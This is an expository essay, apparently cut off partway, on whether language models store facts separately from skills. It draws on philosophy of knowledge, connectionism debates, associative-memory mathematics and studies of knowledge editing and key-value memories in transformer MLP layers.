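# Whether the distinction between stored facts and procedural skills holds for neural networks

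## What it means to say that a network stores a fact or has a skill

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. People usually describe such a model as storing facts and having skills. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model's most likely continuation is "Paris". Given "37 + 48 =", the same model, if it is capable enough, continues with "85". Researchers disagree about whether anything inside the network matches the intuitive account, in which the model looks up "Paris" and works out "85", much as a person remembers the one and calculates the other.

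A fact here is an association of subject, relation and object that a model can complete, such as "Paris, capital of, France". A skill is an ability to give correct outputs for an open-ended range of inputs, such as adding numbers or making a verb agree with its subject. A model recalls a fact when it produces the fact from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the prompt does not supply it.

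### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words; "37" may be one token or two, depending on the model. It then looks up a vector for each token, a list of typically several thousand numbers. From there, the network keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and most of what it does is add to that vector.

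The adding happens in a series of layers, and a large model has dozens of them. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it compares the vector there with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each earlier vector a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information. Without attention, no information about France could reach the word "is", where the model makes its prediction.

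The MLP transforms each position on its own. If *x* is the vector at one position, a simple MLP adds to it

W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and f is a function that pushes negative numbers to zero or near it. Multiplying by W₁ yields thousands of numbers, each of which measures how well *x* matches one row of the matrix. The function f lets the strong matches through, and W₂ turns each of them into a vector that goes into the residual stream. The resemblance to checking a list of keys and reading out the values beside them is one reason why the MLP is the usual candidate for where facts sit. After the last layer the network compares the vector at the final position with one vector for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities.

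Both prompts take the same route. No switch sends "France" to a memory unit and "37" to an adding unit. (Many recent models do choose among several alternative MLPs for each token, but training shapes that choice, and nobody labels the alternatives "facts" and "sums".) A standard transformer also runs all its layers for every token it produces, so a token of "Paris" uses as many layers as a token of "85". The two answers could still differ in how many of those layers they needed, but counting the layers that ran can't show this.

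### Where the distinction comes from

The modern form of the contrast comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946) attacked the view that to do something intelligently is to consult some truth about how to do it and then act on it. In one of his examples, a clever chess player tells a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorizes and can recite them all but still plays badly, because he cannot tell which maxim fits the position or cannot apply the one that does. Telling him a further truth about when to apply the maxims will not help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that no accumulation of knowing-that amounts to knowing-how.

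Ryle also thought that knowing-that depends on knowing-how. Suppose a man once found out the distance from Oxford to Henley and can still recite it from a list. Someone tells him how far Nettlebed is from Henley, but he cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. For Ryle, he no longer really knows the distance from Oxford to Henley, because he has it as a museum has an exhibit rather than as a workshop has a tool. This view is difficult to reconcile with the idea that facts are inert entries. Philosophers still disagree about the distinction. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether there are two types of knowledge here, and Longworth (2025) asks whether factual knowledge is itself a capacity. But Ryle's argument is about what counts as knowing something, so whether it succeeds does not depend on how the brain works or stores facts.

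The claim about storage came from studies of patients with brain damage. In 1980 the psychologists Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words at about the rate of healthy people and kept the skill for months, despite severe amnesia for other aspects of the training. The paper's title used Ryle's terms. Squire and Zola (1996) reviewed later work of this sort in *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems* and distinguished conscious, declarative memory from nondeclarative learning, which includes learning motor skills and artificial grammars. *Contributions of memory circuits to language* (2004) applied the division to ordinary language. In its account, memorized words depend largely on temporal-lobe structures that also serve memory for facts, while grammar depends on a network that includes the basal ganglia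 and also serves motor and cognitive skills.

The line between facts and skills is not clean even in people. Emma Gregory and colleagues studied L.S.J., an amnesic woman who had lost a great deal of factual knowledge, including which artists made famous works. But she kept facts tied to her old skills in art, music, aviation and driving, according to their abstract, which is quoted in Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*. For networks, the human evidence suggests only a hypothesis. Brain damage can separate two kinds of memory because different structures support them, whereas a transformer repeats much the same two parts in layer after layer, all trained on the same objective.

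Psychologists have also built the distinction into software. John Anderson's ACT models, which are computer simulations of human thought, have two memories. Zhang (2026), in *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*, describes the version called ACT-R. Its declarative memory holds chunks, which are small records such as "Washington, D.C. is the capital of United States". Its procedural memory holds production rules of the form "if the goal is this, then do that". Adding 37 and 48 in ACT-R uses both memories. The production rule is roughly that if the goal is to process two digits and a third number is their sum, the system should write out that number. The sum comes from declarative memory, where "3 + 4 = 7" is stored as a chunk. Zhang finds this division problematic because it puts the relation "is the sum of" among the rules, though the relation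 is part of how we understand the world and the pointers inside the chunk are meaningless symbols without it.

In *Representation of Knowledge*, a chapter of a handbook of artificial intelligence, Barr and Davidson (1980) instead classify a very similar sum as procedural. They describe a program that answers "What is the sum of 3 and 4?" as running a procedural model of arithmetic. Both classifications are reasonable, because a system can be built to look up the answer or to calculate it. The subject of a prompt therefore doesn't determine whether a fact or a skill produced the answer, since a model could have memorized "37 + 48 = 85" just as it memorized the answer "Paris".

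### The quarrel over data and procedures

AI researchers of the 1970s treated this as an engineering question of whether to write the knowledge a system needs as statements or as procedures. The declarative camp built theorem provers, which derive answers from logical formulae, and praised them for being economical and easy to modify. The procedural camp pointed to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about toy blocks, and to how directly such a program reaches its answer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, Goldstein and Papert summarized the procedural view that intelligence rests on the ability to use large amounts of diverse knowledge in procedural ways.

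In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) was less partisan than his program might suggest. He compared "All dogs are animals" with "To square a number, multiply it by itself" and remarked that programmers represent the two very differently although they have much in common. He saw a trade-off between the two approaches. Logic is general but slow, and the theorem provers of the day could handle fewer than a hundred facts, often fewer than ten. Programs are fast but do only what somebody planned for. He returned to the subject in a 1975 chapter on the "declarative/procedural controversy". In 1980, Barr and Davidson reported that the battle had "dissolved, rather than resolved". They thought the two positions looked somewhat arbitrary in retrospect, and noted that every AI system used procedures at some level.

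The distinction between facts and skills is still useful. *TTSE* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a language model that acts in an environment over many steps) that keeps its lessons in two lists. One list holds facts about the environment, such as that objects in a closed container are not visible until someone opens it. The other holds advice of the form "under this condition, do this". To sort a new lesson, the model judges whether it is about the environment or the agent, and whether ignoring it would make the task fail or only waste effort. If in doubt, the model puts the lesson in the advice list. The paper reports better results with two lists than with one. It explicitly does not claim that models encode the distinction as an identifiable internal structure, and this caution is right because both lists are text stored outside the weights.

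All of these systems ran on conventional computers, which keep data apart from the program that reads them. Even there, the division between data and program is partly a matter of choice. Winograd notes that a program for calculating orbits holds some of its astronomy in the calculation and some in its constants. Barr and Davidson describe a program that sorts words alphabetically. It contains no statement that A comes before B; it compares the integers that stand for the letters, and the order of the alphabet is implicit in that comparison. A declarative system would list "A comes before B", "B comes before C" and so on, and would leave the sorting method implicit in whatever program read the list. Carl Hewitt went further with what he called actors, in which even the number 3 is a procedure that responds to messages. Still, a programmer chose how to divide data from program in each of these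 systems, and anyone with the source code can see that division.

A trained network has no built-in division between facts and skills. Nobody wrote a table of capitals or an adding routine into it. Training repeatedly adjusted the weights together to improve next-token prediction, and those same weights do whatever storing and processing there is. Some philosophers hold that when facts are stored this way, no single fact has its own location. If the distinction applies to networks at all, it has to show up in how the model behaves when someone changes or removes weights or tests it on new inputs.

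### Four tests

There are four things one can try to measure for any item, be it a capital city or a sum.

| Test | Question | Textbook fact | Textbook skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Can someone change this one item alone? | Yes | No |
| Sharing | How many other inputs use the same weights? | None | Very many |
| Steps | How many successive transformations does the answer need? | One | Several |
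| Reach | Does the model give right answers to inputs outside its training? | No | Yes |

Separability is close to what Barr and Davidson call modularity, the ability to add, modify or delete one data structure more or less independently of the rest. To test a model for it, one would try to make the model answer "Lyon" for the capital of France without changing its other answers, such as those about Italy and Spain. But changing a single output does not by itself show that the model had stored that answer as a separate item. An engineer can add a line to a calculator so that it prints 86 whenever somebody types 37 + 48, which only adds an exception and leaves the adding circuit untouched.

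Sharing is the same issue considered in terms of the weights. Winograd warns that changing a subroutine can have far-reaching effects on the other routines that use it, whereas a fact in a logical system is valid whatever else the system contains. Weights used only for the capital of France would be like such a fact, and weights used for every sum would be like the subroutine. Sharing weights usually makes two facts harder to change separately, but a precise enough change could still alter one without harming the other.

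A child adds 37 and 48 in ordered steps. Seven and eight make fifteen, so the child writes 5 and carries 1, then adds three, four and the carried 1 to get 8. The carry has to come first because the 8 depends on it. The textbook fact has no such order within it, only a key that goes in and a value that comes out.

Reach is the most relevant test for the sum in the opening example. There are 90 two-digit numbers, which make 8,100 ordered pairs, and a large model could have memorized the sums of them all. A right answer to "37 + 48 =" is therefore little evidence that the model can add. Six-digit numbers make 810 billion pairs, more than any training text is likely to spell out, so a model that correctly adds new pairs must be doing something other than reciting. By contrast, knowing every other country's capital would not enable anyone to work out that France's is Paris. But some facts can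 be inferred from others. A model that has never encountered a particular Italian village can guess that its people speak Italian, and will usually be right.

Defining skill by reach also makes it a much less demanding notion than Ryle's. Ryle distinguished drill, which gives a circus seal its tricks, from training, after which the learner can judge and correct his own performance. A pocket calculator has perfect reach within its range, so under the definition used here it has the skill of addition, even though it has no judgement. Ryle would probably have called this a misuse of the word "skill".

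### Kind and degree

Suppose somebody ran all four tests on a few thousand capitals, birthdays, sums, plurals, verb endings and rhymes. If facts and skills differ in kind, the items fall into two groups, with few in between. Items in one group can be changed alone, have their own weights, take one step to produce and lack reach, while items in the other show the opposite on every test. If the difference is one of degree, the items do not divide this way. They might spread out evenly between the two extremes. Or the tests might give conflicting results, so that an item is easy to change alone yet takes many steps to produce. In that case, "fact" and "skill" would each name a set of properties that do not have to occur together.

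Barr and Davidson report that Winograd had already described separability as a matter of degree in 1975. He argued that no system is completely modular, because its data structures always interact to some extent, but that some ways of representing knowledge are more modular than others. He was writing about systems that people had designed to be modular, and a trained network would probably be less so. A few cases that don't fit neatly as facts or skills are therefore weak evidence against a difference of kind, just as a few microbes that are hard to classify don't lead biologists to give up the distinction between plants and animals. Stronger evidence would be a large number of intermediate cases, or tests that regularly give conflicting results.

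### Every lookup is a process

The most common objection to saying that a network stores facts is that recall is itself a computation. The prompt about France passes through dozens of layers before the model outputs "Paris", and researchers can watch intermediate results form along the way. On this view, the model works out "Paris" just as it works out 85, rather than looking it up.

As it stands, this argument proves too much, because it would also imply that databases don't store facts. Suppose a table lists a million places with their capitals, sorted by name. To find France, the database program interprets the query, goes to the middle of the table, compares the name there with "France", discards half of the table and repeats. This takes about twenty comparisons, each dependent on the last, and then the program must read the row and return the right column. Winograd lists four operations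 that any system must perform to use what it holds: deciding what to do next, retrieving candidates, matching them to the problem, and applying the result. A stored statement does none of this by itself. Barr and Davidson make the same point about an encyclopedia, which is only ink on paper without a reader.

The database contains facts even though its search takes twenty comparisons, because the content is separable from the process that reads it. An operator can overwrite "Paris" with "Lyon" without changing the search program, which will still find all the other rows. The argument that recall is a computation therefore counts against the distinction only where the content cannot be separated from the process. This also makes the steps test the weakest of the four when used alone. It is stronger if one also examines the intermediate results. Halfway through the search, the database holds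 a position in a table, which contains no information about Paris, whereas halfway through the sum, the child holds a 5 and a carried 1, which are parts of the answer.

If every change of weights that makes a model name Lyon as the capital of France also disturbs its answers for Italy and Spain, or damages its ability to complete sentences about capitals in general, then what it holds about France is inseparable from how it recalls capitals, and the objection is right. If someone can instead change the answer for France at its source and leave the rest intact, the dozens of layers between prompt and answer are no more evidence against a stored fact than the database's twenty comparisons are.

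## Philosophical arguments about storage spread over shared weights

In the 1980s and 1990s, philosophers asked whether a neural network that uses the same weights for everything it has learned can store anything as a separate item. The networks of the time, then called connectionist models, were small and couldn't answer questions in ordinary language. The best-known argument that a network can't store items separately is about human beliefs. It also applies to language models because a belief, like a stored fact, is content that a system keeps and uses when needed.

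### The argument from two small networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, begin with the assumptions people make about beliefs when they explain each other's behaviour. The paper calls these assumptions propositional modularity, meaning that beliefs are discrete states that have a meaning and that cause actions and further beliefs. On this view, people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs can also act one at a time. Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that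 there is a fact about whether he used one, the other or both.

Older computer models of memory fit this picture well. In a semantic network, a data structure psychologists used in the 1970s, each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, and can check after any search whether the program reached the node for "cats have paws".

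Ramsey and colleagues trained a neural network, Network A, to do a similar job. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs represent an animal and the last eight a property, each as a string of ones and zeros. "Dogs" is 11000011 and "have fur" is 00001111. If every unit connects to every unit in the next tier, the network has 68 weights and five biases (constants that the units add to their totals), so training adjusts 73 numbers. The training set held ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Dogs have fins". Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

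The network now correctly classifies "Dogs have fur" as true, but none of the 73 numbers stores this fact on its own. Many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to the answer, and each also helps with many other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a part in an answer. They then trained Network B in the same way on the original sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the new sentence would add one node, but the differences between Network A and Network B were "many and widespread", and no part of them corresponded to the new sentence.

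Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Philosophers call this position eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues defend only the conditional claim, and they expect some readers to reason in the other direction, that people plainly have beliefs and so human memory does not work like this. That reply is not available for a language model, which certainly is a neural network. But it may not be the kind they had in mind, because their argument covers only networks with widely distributed storage, whose hidden units have no clear meaning of their own. It leaves out networks in which a unit or a small cluster of units stands for a particular feature.

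### What the two networks show

Network A illustrates how facts can come to resemble skills. Its three animals and seven properties make 21 combinations, of which training covered 16. The paper reports the network's answers to two of the other five: it accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". Guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the network generalizes. Still, such answers could have come from the shared weights, because training on five sentences about cats and two about legs had already shaped the weights used for "Cats have legs". This sharing makes individual sentences hard to locate in the weights, and it also lets the network answer sentences it was not trained on.

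The comparison with Network B is weaker than it looks. Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would usually differ throughout as well. Even if retraining changes every weight, a smaller change might have been enough.

Suppose a network has only two weights, *a* and *b*, and gives *a* + *b* as one answer and *a* − *b* as another. Both answers use both weights, so neither weight belongs to just one answer. Yet raising both weights by 1 raises the first answer by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. A change to every weight in a network can therefore affect only one answer. Network A has 73 adjustable numbers and only sixteen answers to preserve, so some combination of changes might well have added "Fish have eggs" without disturbing the rest.

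Ramsey and colleagues discuss an objection of this kind. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. Nobody could tell at a glance where the sentence is stored, but someone who knew the system could erase it without changing the others. They concede that their networks might contain a hidden encoding like this, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument. They reply only that the burden of proof lies with whoever thinks it likely. That reply was reasonable in 1990, but it makes their argument depend on an experiment they did not run.

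### Replies from causes, activity and behaviour

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that such networks have no discrete part for each proposition, but denies that the representation of a proposition therefore has no effect. Geneticists treat the gene that causes sickle-cell anaemia as one item with its own effect, although the complicated arrangement of molecules that makes it up may be of no special interest to a biochemist. Psychologists could likewise treat a belief as one item even if it is scattered across the weights. Egan also mentions a very simple network, by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single distributed representation. If what one adds or deletes really is the distributed part, this example shows in a working network what the two-weight example shows on paper.

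She also points out that beliefs are not fully separate even in the common-sense view. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him. A test of separability therefore should not require every other answer to stay the same when one fact changes. A model that comes to hold that Lyon is the capital of France should also change its answer when asked which country Lyon is the capital of.

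Other critics suggested that each belief might be a pattern of activity in the network's hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each sentence produces its own set of values. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The critics then suggested that the belief might be the disposition to produce the pattern, which persists when the pattern is absent, just as a sugar cube is soluble even while dry. But the same weights underlie all of these dispositions, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that the disposition for the train sentence contributed to Clouseau's conclusion and the one for the hotel sentence did not.

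The point about duration is right, and it also applies to language models. The pattern that "France" sets off does not exist between prompts, so if the fact is stored anywhere, it must be in the weights. The patterns are still good evidence about what the weights do, though they need not match familiar words. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) argues that a network's variables correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. On that view, "capital city" would be a pattern over many such features, and a search for a single unit that stands for it would fail even if the network represented it well.

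*Do True Believers Exist?*, by Stich, describes a test proposed by the philosopher Andy Clark that needs no inner item: a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without the belief. Somebody who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have done so without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects that Clouseau may have drawn his conclusion from the belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered the hotel and concluded the same thing. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the train belief was not a cause. Anyone who deletes part of a network to find out whether it holds a fact runs the same risk, because if the network holds the fact twice, it still gives the answer and the deleted part seems irrelevant.

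In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark goes further and gives up the idea that talk of belief is about inner parts. For him, saying that a sophisticated system knows about rocks and mines describes a whole complex of capacities and skills, which many small specialized networks may support together. Finding that no single part holds the belief would then not show that the system lacks it. This defends beliefs against eliminativism, but only by making knowledge of a fact a matter of having skills. Extended to language models, this view implies that "the model knows that Paris is the capital of France" describes what the model can do and leaves open how its weights are organized.

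### Davies on tacit knowledge

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge, which lies between conforming to a rule and knowing it explicitly. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule. This is a weak condition, since the outputs of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it contains a statement of the rule and uses it. It has tacit knowledge if it contains no such statement but a single mechanism is responsible for the outputs that fit the rule.

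Davies set three conditions. First, the inputs and outputs must have meanings, which he called semantic description. Second, where several input–output pairs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism, or "causal common factor", must produce them all. This is the main condition, causal systematicity. Third, the inputs must share a property that sends them all to that mechanism. Davies called this syntactic structure, in a sense unrelated to grammar.

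Budding illustrates the account with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". In one version, the network uses the same mechanism for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower. In another, it has memorized each sentence separately. The two versions can give identical answers, but changing the shared mechanism alters the answer to every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one memorized entry alters only one answer.

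Davies was writing about rules, but his account can also be applied to facts. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris becomes a small rule that any question about where the Eiffel Tower stands gets the answer "Paris". The rule covers different wordings of the question, as addition covers different numbers. On this account, facts and skills differ in degree, according to how wide a pattern the common mechanism covers. A network that memorized every sentence separately would be the easiest to change one entry at a time, but it would not count as knowing the fact.

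Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge, because he thought they lacked the required syntactic structure. In a conventional program, a symbol is the same wherever it occurs. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes a network, discussed by Smolensky, that has no single representation of coffee, because each pattern for coffee also reflects the scene in which it appears. If "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce no common pattern, the same mechanism may not process both.

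### Budding's case for language models

Budding keeps the first two conditions and relaxes the one that Davies thought networks failed to meet. In her version, the model only has to give inputs with similar meanings nearby vectors, rather than an identical shared property. She credits this closeness to the embedding layer, the part of the model that turns words into vectors.

This may concede more to Davies than necessary. In a standard transformer, the vector the model first looks up for a token is the same in every prompt, and context alters it only in later layers. Two prompts that name the Eiffel Tower in the same words therefore share an identical property at the input, which is what Davies asked for. Nearness between vectors matters when a prompt refers to the tower in other words, but it is a weak guarantee, because a network can process two nearby vectors quite differently.

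Budding relies on Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) for evidence of causal systematicity. They edited an MLP in GPT-J, an early large language model, so that the model gave a new answer about a chosen fact. They then measured whether paraphrases of the prompt also got the new answer (generalization) and whether unrelated prompts kept their old ones (specificity). A perfect common factor would score 100% on both. Budding reports that generalization was high and specificity relatively high, and concludes that the MLP works as a kind of causal common factor. She calls the evidence compelling but preliminary.

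When an edit made for one wording also changes the answers to its paraphrases, that is good evidence that the paraphrases share a pathway. It is much weaker evidence that the original answer came from the edited MLP, since an edit anywhere on the shared pathway could have the same effect. Budding reports that Peter Hase and colleagues found edits in other places about as effective, as one would expect if many points lie on that pathway. Davies's condition requires only that a common cause exists, so the edits are some evidence that GPT-J meets it. They do not show that the cause is in the edited MLP, and Budding allows that it may extend over several layers.

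The imperfect scores are a further difficulty because Davies's condition is all or nothing, and is met only if one mechanism is behind all the wordings. If an edit changes the model's responses to nine paraphrases out of ten, the tenth may have a separate mechanism, or the edit may have missed part of a mechanism that all ten share. Budding considers a third possibility, that the common factors in a network with distributed representation have no sharp boundaries. Tacit knowledge would then come in degrees, and a model could know one fact more tacitly than another.

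### Whether knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that

Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge deserves to be called knowledge. The philosophers who took up Ryle's distinction between knowing-how and knowing-that disagree on the more basic question of whether the two are different kinds of knowledge.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. On their view, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. Part of their case is grammatical. "She knows how to ride" has the same construction as "she knows where to turn", and knowing where to turn is plainly knowing a fact. They also reject Ryle's regress argument, because a man who opens a door by turning the knob uses his knowledge that the door opens that way without having to consult it first.

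A beginner can watch a cyclist, think truly "that is a way for me to ride", and still fall off. Stanley and Williamson answer this objection by saying that a person who knows how to ride must think of the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation". Ryle's followers suspect that this phrase just means ability. But the simpler view, that knowing how to do something is being able to do it, also faces an objection. A pianist who has lost her arms can no longer play, and it is natural to say that she still knows how.

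A language model would have to meet different conditions under the two views to count as knowing something. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a model that adds correctly knows how to add only if it can know facts, in this case a fact about some way of adding. In the Paris case, the model has a disposition to complete sentences, which may not amount to knowing a fact. Ryle's followers don't object to dispositions as such, but they would compare a model that could only finish the sentence to the man who can only recite the distance from Oxford to Henley.

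Neither view implies anything about storage, and nor does Ryle's own argument. For example, Stanley and Williamson could count the production rules in ACT-R as knowledge of facts even though ACT-R stores them outside its declarative memory.

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning, rejects the distinction in *Facts versus skills* (2009), arguing that "what we call 'facts' and what we call 'skills' are the very same thing". His main example is knowing which pedal is the accelerator. A practised driver just accelerates, without separately remembering which pedal it is, finding it and remembering how to press it, so the knowledge of the pedal is contained in the skill. He thinks knowing in general works this way, and that a reader spots a fallacy as a driver spots a dog running across the road, without going through a list. He allows exceptions, such as the checklist that a pilot recites and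 acts on before landing.

The example shows that the same knowledge can take either form, but the two forms differ in how quickly they adjust to a change. If an airline adds an item to the checklist, the pilot reads out one more line. If a manufacturer swapped the pedals, the practised driver could learn of the swap from a single sentence but would keep pressing the wrong pedal for some time.

### What would count as storage

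Philosophical argument can settle what conditions a network must meet to store a fact. For Davies, the same cause must produce the network's answer however it is asked for the capital of France. Propositional modularity requires that this cause not also produce the network's answer about the capital of Italy. A stored fact must meet both conditions, but its cause can be spread over any number of weights.

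Suppose three networks each correctly answer ten differently worded questions about the capital of France and ten about the capital of Italy. The first stores sentences, because it has a separate entry for each question and needs ten changes to move the French capital to Lyon. The second stores facts, because its answers about each country have a single cause, and one change gives all ten questions about France the new answer without affecting those about Italy. The third has at most a skill of naming capitals, because any change that affects its answers about France also affects those about Italy. Argument alone cannot show which of these networks a trained language model resembles, and the model may well resemble one for Paris and another for the mayor of a small town.

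## What the mathematics of memory says about tables and rules

For a small enough memory, one can calculate whether a single change can make Lyon the stored capital of France without altering what is stored about Italy. The simplest such memory is an associative memory, a matrix that returns a stored vector (the value) when multiplied by the matching input vector (the key). *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces the idea to work that Amari, Anderson, Nakano and Kohonen published in 1972.

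### Two capitals in one matrix

To store one pair, multiply every number in the value by every number in the key and write the products in a grid. Mathematicians call this grid an outer product and write it vkᵀ. To store several pairs, add their grids:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Let the key for France be (1, 0) and the key for Italy (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Let the value for Paris be (1, 1) and the value for Rome (1, −1).

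| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Grid for France and Paris | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Grid for Italy and Rome | 0.6, 0.8 | −0.6, −0.8 |
| Their sum, W | 1.6, 0.8 | 0.4, −0.8 |

Both facts are in the left-hand column of W. The 1.6 is 1 from France plus 0.6 from Italy, and the 0.4 is 1 minus 0.6. Someone who saw only the sum couldn't tell how much each country contributed to either number.

Multiplying W by the key for France gives (1.6, 0.4), which is the vector for Paris plus 0.6 times the vector for Rome. The 0.6 is the overlap between the two keys, their dot product: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8. For keys of length 1, the general formula is

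Wkⱼ = vⱼ + the sum over all other pairs of (kᵢ · kⱼ)vᵢ

The first term is the stored value, and the rest is interference from the other pairs.

Both answers are still right despite the interference. A language model chooses the token whose vector has the highest dot product with its output. The output for France scores 2.0 against Paris and 1.2 against Rome. Italy's key returns (1.6, −0.4), which scores 1.2 against Paris and 2.0 against Rome. Without any overlap the scores would have been 2 and 0, so the interference has cut the margin from 2 to 0.8.

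### Changing one capital

Now let an engineer try to make France return Lyon, with the vector (−1, 1). The output for France has to change by r = (−2.6, 0.6), the difference between what she wants and what W gives now. She needs a grid Δ to add to W such that Δk = r, where k is the key for France. Many grids satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

Δ = rkᵀ / (k · k)

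Each row of Δ must give a fixed number when multiplied by k. Any part of the row at right angles to k would make the row longer without affecting that number, so the shortest row is a multiple of k. This makes Δ a single outer product, or rank-one matrix. The edit therefore amounts to adding one more pair to the memory, with France as the key and the missing difference as the value.

With this edit, W has the rows (−1, 0.8) and (1, −0.8), and France returns exactly (−1, 1). But Italy's output shrinks from (1.6, −0.4) to (0.04, −0.04). Rome still has the highest score, 0.08 against 0 for Paris, but almost any further interference would change the answer. The smallest change to the matrix is not the one that disturbs the other answers least, because it shifts the output for any other key of length 1 by r times that key's overlap with France.

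To keep Italy's output unchanged, the engineer can write along a direction at right angles to Italy's key. Scaled so that its dot product with the key for France is 1, that direction is (1, −0.75). The new W has the rows (−1, 2.75) and (1, −1.25). France again returns Lyon, and Italy returns (1.6, −0.4), as it did before the edit. This edit changes all four numbers in W, whereas the edit that nearly erased Rome changed only two.

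A realistic memory holds more keys than it has dimensions, so no direction is at right angles to all the others. The best the engineer can do is to minimize the total squared disturbance over the old keys. She collects them in C, the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ. If δ is one row of Δ, its contribution to the disturbance is δᵀCδ, and its product with k must equal the matching entry of r. Minimizing under that constraint makes δ proportional to C⁻¹k, which gives

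Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The update is still rank-one, but C⁻¹ turns it away from directions common among the old keys. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, applies this formula to a matrix in an MLP.

Ordinary training also updates weights by adding outer products. When a linear layer learns from one example by gradient descent, its input acts as the address and the error signal as the content, as *VisionHOPE* (2026) explains. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) treats any linear layer trained this way as a key-value memory of its training examples. That includes a layer trained to add, so being able to write a weight matrix as a sum of key-value pairs is not evidence that it holds facts. To tell whether it does, one has to look at what the keys and values are.

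### What the keys in an MLP respond to

The MLP formula W₂ · f(W₁ · x) can also be written as the sum f(k₁ · x)v₁ + f(k₂ · x)v₂ + …, where the keys kᵢ are the rows of W₁ and the values vᵢ are the columns of W₂. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined the keys and values in a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer, found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them.

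The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the passages for a key often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic or meaning. One key responded to passages about television shows, and another to passages ending in a range of times.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues compared each value's top word with the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, and matched in at most 3.5% of cases in the upper layers. The upper-layer rate is thousands of times better than chance, but it still means that few pairs work as simple entries of the form "after this pattern, predict that word". A typical passage activated hundreds of pairs in each layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's overall top word was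 not the top word of any single pair.

An MLP has the form of a key-value memory, but most of its entries are not facts such as "capital of France, Paris". An entry for passages that end in a range of times is useful in many sentences, so by the sharing test it is more like a piece of a skill. The fact about Paris could still be in the MLP as a combination of entries. W₂ by itself is an associative memory like the one above, and its key is the whole pattern of activity across thousands of entries. "The capital of France" may produce a pattern that overlaps little with any other, even if no single entry is specific to France.

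### Why an efficient memory needs overlap

A memory wastes most of its weights if it avoids the overlap that was a nuisance in the example with two countries. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights but has room for only 1,000 keys at right angles to one another. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that a matrix can store far more with random keys, with the number of pairs growing almost in proportion to the number of weights, provided that each key has a different value.

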